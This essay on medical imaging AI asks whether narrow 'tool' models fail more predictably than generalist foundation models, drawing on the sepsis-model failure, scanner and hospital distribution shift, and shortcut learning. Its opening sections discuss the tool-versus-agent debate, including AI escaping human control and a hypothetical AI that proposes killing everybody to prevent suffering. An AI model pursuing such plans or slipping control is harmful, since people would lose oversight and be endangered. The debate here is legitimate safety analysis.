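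A system can be an acceptable tool by Aguirre's standards and still be unfit to read a chest X-ray. Aguirre lists a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, among the least problematic kinds of AI. That makes sense if the danger is a machine escaping human control, but a weak model puts patients at more risk than a strong one because it misses more disease.

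When a hospital replaces a narrow detector with a passive generalist model, the fourth premise still holds, because doctors still decide what to do. The first three premises are in doubt, and Karnofsky's version of the argument doesn't depend on them.

### Will tools stay tools?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will keep turning tools into agents because agents are worth more to them. For example, people who get directions from Google Maps would rather reach their destination without having to drive. Human checking also limits how much time a tool can save. Suppose a radiologist spends four minutes examining a scan and four writing the report. Software that writes the report instantly cuts the total from eight minutes to four, but improving the software further won't reduce it unless the examination is also shortened.

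Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when not to, it should do at least as well as a tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. For example, an imaging system that can request a second view of the chest might clarify a finding that is uncertain on the first film.

Karnofsky had already answered one version of this objection, that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. Anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution, and the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky's wider case that tool AI isn't trivial to build, and isn't obviously how developers should or will build general AI, according to the summary in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*

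Aguirre largely accepts the objection. Aguirre thinks general AI has so far been tool-like mainly because it wasn't competent enough for people to trust it with complex actions, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre therefore wants the law to make agents expensive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control, rely more on the market. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a stronger safety record than Uber and Cruise and was also more successful.

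None of this shows that a generalist model's errors are harder to foresee while it remains a tool. But generality probably makes turning a tool into an agent easier. A model that already follows written instructions about many kinds of scan needs less new engineering than a detector that produces a single score before it can order a test.

### Harm with people in charge

A tool can also do harm while people make every decision. *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. Anyone who sees both will know which to reject, so displaying the plans before carrying them out is a protection. A radiologist who sees "no pneumothorax" next to a film lacks that protection, because the output looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

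Gwern adds that a summary may omit a suggestion's drawback or present the suggestion too favourably, and that people check less as they come to trust a tool. They may also lose the skill to check. Something similar happened in chess. At first, grandmasters who were allowed to use chess programs chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, losses increasingly came from the human player's mistakes.

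Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a person can usefully approve every output. They expect that the person would end up approving outputs without really checking them, or that the arrangement would lose out to a faster, less safe alternative. They argue that control can take many other forms. Organisations can audit a system before and during use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict what it has access to, and have it pass uncertain cases to a person. But passing cases on works only if the risky ones can be identified, as they could be for model A by the type of machine.

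Deliberate misuse matters less for chest X-rays than for many other uses of AI. Tegmark responds to the risk of misuse by noting that governments already restrict who may have plastic explosives, which are controllable but very dangerous. Aguirre compares tool AI to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off your leg, but you can learn in advance how that happens. The question here is whether you can also learn in advance how an imaging model fails.

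### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a narrow medical model that later failed in use. The model used patients' health records, not images, to score their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It predicted one condition, and doctors decided how to respond to its alerts, so the first and fourth premises held.

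Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

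Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure to the model's use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these prescriptions can do well on old records while flagging infections that doctors already suspect. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as an error that is hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs, but here it went uncaught in one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the model as a penalised logistic regression, a linear classifier trained in a way that discourages large weights.

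Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which the researcher considered imprecise. Even a narrow task can be ambiguous, and a test result means little to a hospital that defines the disease differently.

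The model's performance also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could have used this information when deciding whether to install the model, but researchers discovered it only after the model was in wide use.

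Epic says it has since improved the model. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the simpler first version on every measure at every site.

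Epic's sepsis model still behaved differently from site to site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. Epic does state one limit on the model's valid operating range in advance, telling hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell under that exclusion.

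These studies measured the accuracy of narrow models and compared none of them with a generalist model, so they can't show which kind fails more predictably. They do show that the third premise doesn't follow from the first. The original model kept to its task and still surprised the hospitals that used it. A defender of narrow tools could reply that its failure was at least easy to measure, because researchers needed only the scores and a definition of sepsis. Checking thousands of free-text reports would take far more work. That defence is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that people can find and correct a narrow system's failures afterwards, not the claim that they know them beforehand.

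### What imaging evidence can test

Imaging studies can test parts of all four premises, ideally by running narrow and generalist models on the same cases. They can't settle whether companies will turn tools into agents, or what "tool" should mean.

1. **Staying within the task.** A model with fixed outputs can't wander off into other tasks. Researchers can still check whether it gives a confident answer to an image it was never meant to see, and whether it detects the disease or a shortcut, meaning a cue that merely accompanied the disease in the training data.
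2. **Testing the whole task.** If the original tests covered the cases that matter, their results should hold up at other hospitals, on other scanners and in patients with rarer diseases.
3. **Knowing and containing the failures.** Errors should fall mostly in groups that somebody can name beforehand, or come with low confidence, so that a hospital can pass those cases to a person.
4. **Keeping the decisions with people.** Experiments can compare doctors' readings with and without a model's output, and count how many of its errors they catch and how many they adopt.

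## Accuracy when hospitals, scanners and diseases change

Researchers use external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere else, to find out whether its original tests covered the cases that matter. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed the accuracy of CT and MRI models whose developers had reported results for both the original patient group and an outside one. Only six studies qualified, and all of them tested narrow models rather than generalist ones, for tasks such as finding neck fractures or telling COVID-19 from influenza on a chest CT.

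Most losses were small. AUC fell in all four studies that reported it, by a median of about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues say that specificity fell further, by up to 24 percentage points, and that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. In the four studies that report both measures, the results are less consistent than this summary suggests.

| Task | Sensitivity, at home and elsewhere | Specificity, at home and elsewhere |
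|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | 87.9%, 83.4% | 87.2%, 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96%, 95% | 68%, 67% |
| Cancer on MRI, another model | 79.5%, 74.3% | 91%, 92.8% |
| Neck fracture, CT | 85%, 86% | 94%, 70% |

Elsewhere, only two of the four models had sensitivity above 85%, and specificity rose for two. The 24-point fall in specificity comes from the fracture study, which had only 50 patients without a fracture. Only one of the four models gave more false alarms without also missing more cases.

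In two rows, sensitivity fell while specificity rose. This happens when a model's scores drift downwards and the threshold stays the same, as in the five-film example with the new X-ray machine. Lowering the threshold might restore sensitivity, but the hospital would need some labelled cases of its own to know which way the scores had drifted.

Suleman and colleagues also cite a larger review of 86 radiology algorithms. Of these, 81% were less accurate on outside data, and nearly a quarter had their AUC fall by at least 0.10. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that a narrow model will do worse in a new place, but much less confident about by how much.

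Changing scanners can sharply reduce a narrow tool's accuracy. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested a standard narrow program that finds dividing cells on slides of breast cancer. Its average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test slides came from the same scanner, but 0.325 when the training slides came from a single different scanner.

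### Why variety in training might help

A network trained only on images from one scanner cannot learn which features come from the scanner and which from the disease. A foundation model's training images can come from many more sources. In pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues on these grounds that encoders pretrained on slides from many laboratories should cope with new stains and scanners better than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

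Ozkan and Boix (2023), in *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis*, tested the underlying idea under controlled conditions. They trained networks of the same type to recognise 11 organs on CT slices. Some were each trained on slices from a single viewing direction, and one was trained on slices from all three. The researchers withheld particular combinations of organ and direction from training, such as every left kidney viewed from the front. A network trained only on front views then had no left kidneys to learn from and couldn't recognise them. The network trained on all three directions still had left kidneys viewed from above and from the side, and could use some of what it learned from those views.

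Ozkan and Boix also ran the experiment with handwritten digits on five different backgrounds, which gave them enough images to test variety and quantity separately. Giving the single-background networks five times as many images did not make up for the missing combinations. In another test, they grouped unrelated digits into one class, so that learning one set of digits did not help the network recognize the other. Accuracy on the withheld digits then fell to chance. Variety helped only when the new case had something in common with cases the network had already seen. Similarly, training a pneumothorax detector on a million skin photographs may do little to improve it.

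The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 8% in organ recognition, comes from combinations the networks had seen in training. The task was also to name organs, which may be easier to learn across different kinds of scan than faint signs of disease. Ozkan and Boix measured accuracy and did not try to predict individual errors.

### Features that give away the hospital

Broad training can also teach a model unwanted patterns. Every pathology laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently, and training without labels doesn't teach an encoder to ignore these differences.

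de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology foundation models using 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

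with both counts added up over all the images. If 30 of an image's 50 neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, that image alone would give 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, which was worse than the 0.84 of the older Phikon. From Phikon-v2's features, a linear classifier could name the centre 99.3% of the time.

To see how this affected diagnosis, the researchers classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, whenever the vote was wrong, checked where the misleading neighbours came from. They did this only for two cancers for which all five centres had supplied images, so by chance a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the image's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

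These errors have an identifiable cause, so anyone who knows which centres supplied which diagnoses can guess which images are at risk. This prediction is harder for a hospital that supplied no training images. The model will presumably place its slides near those of whichever training centre they resemble, and the hospital may have no way to find out which one.

PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026, extended this work to 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres. A classifier could identify a slide's hospital from every model's features, with 88% to 98% accuracy. One model confidently labelled an obviously malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

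PathoROB uses a revised index that runs from 0 to 1:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same diagnosis from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another diagnosis from the same centre. If SO is 30 and OS is 10, the index is 0.75. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the study. BIFOLD reports that the best were large models trained on more diverse data and models trained on both images and text, which partly supports the argument from variety.

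Differences between scanners also affect these models. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compares five foundation models on lung cancer slides scanned on several machines. For four models, the slides clustered by scanner instead of by specimen. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected when plotted, but its predictions also became steadier after a correction for the scanner.

A classifier can still ignore information in the features about the hospital, so hospitals want to know whether models built this way lose more accuracy than the alternative. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets, an older type of image network. They left every encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top to detect cancer in small tissue images. An ordinary test splits the images randomly into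 training and test sets. Yajnik and colleagues also grouped the images by appearance into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the test images looked different from the training images.

Every model lost accuracy, with average AUC losses ranging from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another, where overlapping patients had probably inflated the original scores. The stronger foundation models, such as Virchow2 and UNI2, lost about 0.07 on average, while the ResNets and some earlier foundation models lost up to 0.36. The stronger models' results also varied less between clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with more than 0.15 for the weaker ones. That makes their loss at a new hospital easier to predict, but because the standard deviation is larger than the average loss, a hospital could still see almost no loss or several times the average.

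Broad medical pretraining may explain only part of the stronger models' advantage in this test, because the encoders also differed in design and size. The ResNets are also a poor substitute for a commercial narrow tool, since a company would normally train the whole network for the task. The results support using a pathology foundation model as the starting point for a narrow product, but they don't show how a generalist product would compare with a narrow one, because all fourteen models did the same narrow tasks.

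### Correcting for the laboratory

Developers can try to remove the laboratory's signature after pretraining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses tissue a laboratory prepared with 13 stains and digitised on seven scanners. During training, the model receives a small image of one spot and has to find the same spot among 900 images that share a different combination of stain and scanner. Because all 900 have the same colouring, the model can identify the match only from the tissue.

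The researchers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models, and the PathoROB index rose for all of them, to between 0.84 and 0.91. Some of that gain was to be expected because they had used the index to decide when to stop training. The average AUC on 38 separate cancer tasks also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038, which is better evidence of improvement. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a different method raised the average index across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

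On one set of images from TCGA, a large public cancer archive, SPECTRA made classification worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. Each tissue-source code in TCGA stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model can score well by recognising the source. The scores without SPECTRA may have been too high for this reason, or SPECTRA may have removed useful biological information along with the colouring. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The stated confidence of some models also became less reliable.

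Training on a few local cases may be a simpler remedy. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), adding even a small share of slides from the new hospital to the training set quickly improved the grading, although the test involved only two hospitals. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, several foundation models classified soft-tissue tumours well despite new stains and scanners, especially after training that included a small number of slides with varied stains. Both remedies require the hospital to know that its slides differ and to have someone label them.

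### General-purpose against medical-pretrained models

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, MedVLMBench, asks a different question about breadth, which is whether medical pretraining helps a vision-language model. Its 18 models are general-purpose ones such as CLIP and Gemma 3 and their medical-pretrained relatives, with no narrow tool among them, and its scores measure accuracy. Zhong and colleagues estimated the gap between the two groups with a mixed-effects model, which allows for some datasets being harder than others and some model families being stronger:

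score = a + β × G + dataset effect + family effect + model effect + noise

G is 1 for a general-purpose model and 0 for a medical-pretrained one, so β is the average advantage of the general-purpose models. A β of −0.04 means the general-purpose models scored an average of four points lower out of 100. The table gives each estimate with its 95% interval.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUC) | Questions about images (accuracy) |
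|---|---|---|
| Neither group adapted | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Only the general-purpose models adapted | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar types of image | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

For diagnosis, the data are consistent with no difference between the two groups, because the interval includes zero in both comparisons that treated them alike. The clear gap of 0.18 comes from comparing models that had seen training cases for the task with models that had not, so it mostly reflects the value of labelled cases. On the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, for example, adaptation raised the general-purpose models' average AUC from 0.504, which is equivalent to guessing, to 0.845. For questions about images, medical pretraining helped when neither group had been adapted. After both had been adapted, results on unfamiliar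 types of image tended to favour the general-purpose models.

The bottom row comes closest to a test of distribution shift, but "unfamiliar" there refers only to the type of image. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't capture changes in scanner, hospital or patient population. Some of the datasets are also very small. The best general-purpose model beat the best medical-pretrained one, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.813, on a set of retinal photographs with only 56 test images.

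### Gemini on a narrow model's best and worst cases

Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, made one of the few direct comparisons between narrow models and a general-purpose one, Gemini. The models outlined bowel polyps, retinal blood vessels, and breast tumours on ultrasound. For each task, the researchers ran a narrow model on the whole test set and ranked the images by its Dice score. They then tested Gemini, through its image-generation tool, on the 5% of images where the narrow model did best and the 5% where it did worst. Gemini received a written instruction but no training for the tasks.

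| Dice score out of 100 | Narrow model, easy cases | Gemini, easy cases | Narrow model, hard cases | Gemini, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 97.4 | 87.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Breast tumours | 95.2 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| Retinal vessels | 91.5 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 28.3 |

The narrow models did much better on the easy cases. Gemini did better on the hard polyps and tumours, which Zhang, Chen and Zhou take as a sign of robustness. They suggest that a model trained on a huge variety of pictures can use what it has learned about objects and edges in general when a case looks unusual. The narrow model was better throughout on retinal vessels, which are thin and faint.

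The way the researchers chose the cases undermines this conclusion. Suppose two models each outline 950 of 1,000 polyps with a Dice score of 90 and miss the other 50 completely, and that their misses are unrelated. On model A's worst 50 images, A scores 0 and B averages about 86. On B's worst 50, the scores are reversed. The models are equally good, but whichever one the researchers use to pick the hard cases will look fragile.

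A fairer test would pick the hard cases without looking at either model's score, for instance by taking images that experts found difficult, or would report each model's results on the other's worst cases. Either version would still test only difficulty, not what happens when a hospital changes its equipment or its patients, because the hard images came from the same test sets as the easy ones.

Gemini's Dice score fell from 87.7 on one set of polyps to 23.6 on the other. It would have scored about the same on both if its failures were unrelated to the narrow model's, so many of the images the narrow model failed on were hard for Gemini too, which limits its value as a backup. A score of 23.6 is also a failure by any clinical standard, even though it is higher than the narrow model's 4.3.

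The scores may slightly understate Gemini's accuracy on the retina, because it sometimes traced fine vessels that the human annotators had missed. The test also used a 2025 model and simple prompts, so the exact scores will be out of date. Using a newer model would not fix the problem with the selection.

### Can anyone forecast the loss?

A hospital could plan for a loss of accuracy if it knew the size of the loss in advance. It could estimate the loss from published results if models that do better on familiar data lose less accuracy, or lose a consistent amount.

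*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tests whether a model's accuracy predicts its robustness to staining changes. It covers 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of tumours, from tissue slides. Nearly all were small classifiers built on foundation models. The researchers measured each model's AUC on the original slides and on versions that simulated four other staining conditions. The correlation between original AUC and robustness was only −0.28, so original AUC accounts for about 8% of the variation in robustness. The correlation was stronger for classifiers built on UNI2-h, at −0.51, and there was no clear relationship for those built on H-Optimus-1. A hospital may still do well to choose the model with the best published AUC, but it can't use that figure to tell how much accuracy the model will lose when staining changes.

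Model size is no better a guide. Yajnik and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.22 between the number of parameters and AUC on dissimilar images, and the gains levelled off at around 600 million parameters. The amount of training data looked more useful in the PathoROB work, where it had a correlation of 0.692 with robustness, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) digitised the same slides on different scanners in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. But in that study, neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

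Hospitals may be able to predict failures better from the type of change than from the type of model. Yajnik and colleagues altered images in eleven ways and averaged the AUC over a range of strengths. Noise, changes in brightness and file compression lowered the AUC most, to averages of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Changes in staining gave about 0.6 to 0.75, and blurring, rotation, cropping and zooming gave 0.8 to 1.0. The researchers searched for the most harmful version of each change, so everyday results should be better. The broad order is still useful, because it means a laboratory about to start compressing its files has more reason to retest its software than one whose slides are sometimes rotated.

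For radiology, *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that changing scanners reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT, perhaps because an MRI's appearance depends more on the scanner's settings. Yet Suleman and colleagues saw the sharper falls in specificity with CT. Their six studies changed the patients and the hospital as well as the scanner, so both findings can be right. A hospital that receives a model from elsewhere usually faces all these changes at once.

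A hospital can also estimate a model's accuracy from its own unlabelled images. The simplest method is to average the model's confidence. If a model is 90% confident on average across 1,000 new scans, and its confidence matches its accuracy, about 900 of its answers should be right. Distribution shift can break that match. In the scanner study by Thiringer and colleagues, confidence became less reliable on some scanners even where AUC barely changed, so a hospital using this method could get a falsely reassuring estimate.

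It is also possible to measure how different the new images look. In one such measure, the proxy A-distance, researchers train a program to tell the old images from the new ones and record its error rate, e:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2e)

If the program can only guess, its error rate e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is 2. Aubreville found that this measure did not reflect how much the mitosis detector's performance dropped, probably because a program can tell two scanners apart by a tint that doesn't affect the detector, while a subtle change in sharpness could ruin the detector's performance. PathoROB suggests that the same would happen with foundation models, because when a classifier can identify the hospital from almost any model's features, nearly every hospital looks distant from every other.

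The remaining option is to test the model on labelled local cases, which measures its accuracy directly. With 200 labelled scans and an accuracy of about 90%, the estimate is good to within roughly four percentage points. Measuring sensitivity for a rare condition takes many more scans. If 20 films in 1,000 show a pneumothorax, 200 films will contain about four, and a hospital would have to collect around 5,000 to get 100. It can do this for one finding, but repeating it for each of Pillar-0's 366 findings would be a large research project, even though the same scans could be used for several findings.

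None of these studies predicted how much accuracy a narrow model and a generalist model would each lose on the same cases. The evidence gives hospitals little reason to assume that either kind's loss will be more predictable.

### Putting the two kinds together

Some researchers combine narrow and generalist models. *GSCo* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedDr, a 40-billion-parameter generalist pretrained on medical data, and used the outputs of narrow models to guide its answers. The researchers fine-tuned ten small networks on each of 20 diagnosis datasets, which made 200 narrow models.

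MedDr makes the final decision using the image and two kinds of help from narrow models: a diagnosis from each model, and the labels of the five most similar past cases, which a narrow model finds in a database. On nine datasets, either kind of help raised MedDr's score (accuracy or F1, depending on the task) by about 20 points out of 100 on average.

On its own, MedDr usually did worse than the narrow models, although it ranked fourth and fifth among all the models on two datasets that it had trained on. The combined system had the best overall ranking, and it beat both the generalists and the narrow models on all 12 diagnosis datasets that He and colleagues call "out-of-domain", meaning only that MedDr had not trained on them. The narrow models had trained on every one of those datasets, so the result shows that a generalist can take on a new task with help from models already trained for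 it. It doesn't show that the combined system would stay accurate at a new hospital, where the narrow models might fail together.

The combination also did better than a simple vote among the narrow models. In one example, the narrow models split evenly over a colon image and MedDr gave the right answer. In another, most of the similar cases from the database showed pneumonia, but MedDr correctly called the film normal. An older generalist, Med-Flamingo, mostly copied the labels of the similar cases and never did better than a vote among them. MedDr's advantage therefore depends on sometimes overriding the narrow models or the similar cases, and some of those overrides will be mistakes. He and colleagues measured how often the final answers were right, which doesn't show whether anyone could tell in advance when MedDr should override these sources.

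## Errors concentrated in particular patients and look-alike conditions

Knowing how much accuracy a model has lost doesn't tell a hospital which patients are affected. If the errors fall mostly on an identifiable group, staff can check that group's scans themselves. One common cause of such clusters is a model's reliance on a shortcut, a cue that merely accompanies the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and uneven mixes of patients among the sources of shortcuts.

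### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

The classic cases date from 2018 and 2020, and both involve narrow models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two sites and 0.815 on films from Indiana, though the Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia. The results from the training sites also suggested a problem, because the network did much better on the mixed films than on films from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or NIH alone (0.733).

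This happened because pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films but only 1.2% of the NIH's. As a result, about 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from these two sources.

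Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 had an even easier shortcut, because several research groups had taken all their positive films from one source and all their negative films from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive films from scientific publications and websites and negative films from the NIH. Networks trained on these films lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.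 They relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of a film, which differed in style between the two sources. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative film made the predicted odds of COVID-19 move with the marker, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that partly detects sex will look accurate in both but fail wherever the proportions differ.

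### Chest drains

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the air. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an early measurement by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a narrow DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Patients without drains include those nobody has treated yet, who need the detector most.

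Vision-language models show the same pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on chest X-rays and text, using prompts and no further training. It compared how well they detected pneumothorax when every patient with the condition had a chest drain and when none did. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another set of films, which is slightly worse than chance, so the absence of drains could do little to reduce its accuracy.

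Some of the gap may come from the size of the pneumothorax, because doctors tend to drain large ones and watch small ones. Sourget and colleagues used a different score from the earlier work and included no narrow detector, so the two results can't show which kind of model relies more on drains. They do show that learning from reports doesn't remove the problem. Reports often mention the drain and the pneumothorax together, so contrastive training may link them.

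The training data may matter more than the type of network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* compares network designs across four collections of chest X-rays and finds that none was consistently robust and that the characteristics of the data were the main driver of failure.

Finding a shortcut in a model's features doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher removed most of the information about the hospital from the features of UNI, a pathology foundation model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the accuracy in identifying disease therefore didn't depend on recognising the hospital. The review adds that removing such information can also do harm, because hospitals differ in how sick their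 patients are as well as in their equipment.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose a test set contains 100 films with a pneumothorax, and 90 of them show a chest drain. One detector relies on the edge of the collapsed lung and misses 10 films at random. Another relies on the drain and misses the 10 films without one. Both have a sensitivity of 90%. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the first would still detect 90% of pneumothoraces and the second would detect none.

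D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. A developer who relies on that test may therefore pick the drain detector by chance.

In this example, the patients without drains are a hidden subgroup, meaning a group that the labels don't identify and that has a much higher error rate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subgroups. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a model can do well on the label overall while missing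 one type. The paper suggests giving test images more detailed labels, looking for patterns in the errors, or using a program to group similar images and compare the groups.

Most audits divide patients by what the hospital has recorded, such as age or sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures don't always match those categories. Automatic grouping can miss failures too, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Programs usually group images by the model's own features, but training tends to make a network ignore variations in how a machine takes the image, so a variation that still causes errors may barely show in those features.

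A generalist model's average accuracy can conceal errors in more subgroups than a narrow tool's can, and sometimes it conceals failure on an entire finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays, including 432 films with a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-7B, a medically trained one, identified none of the pneumothoraces. On one of these films, the medical models MedGemma and Lingshu correctly described the edge of the collapsed lung.

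A hospital that has run this test knows that a negative result from either model is uninformative, but the test has to be run for every finding. A narrow pneumothorax detector that never returned a positive result would fail its first test.

### Bowel injuries and other injured organs

Errors can also be concentrated in patients with conditions that look like the target disease. After a car crash, for example, free fluid on an abdominal CT scan may come from a torn bowel or a torn liver. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five models for detecting bowel injury, using scans from 23 centres. It is one of the few studies to test both task-specific models and models built on foundation models on the same patients.

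The first foundation model, MedCLIP, was not trained for the task and flagged a patient when at least four of five prompts gave a positive result. The second, RadDINO, supplied frozen features to a linear classifier, so in use it was a narrow model with a broad encoder. The task-specific models were a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer, and a group of networks from Team Oxygen, which had won a public competition on these data. All the models except MedCLIP learned from the same 3,147 patients, 71 of whom had a bowel injury.

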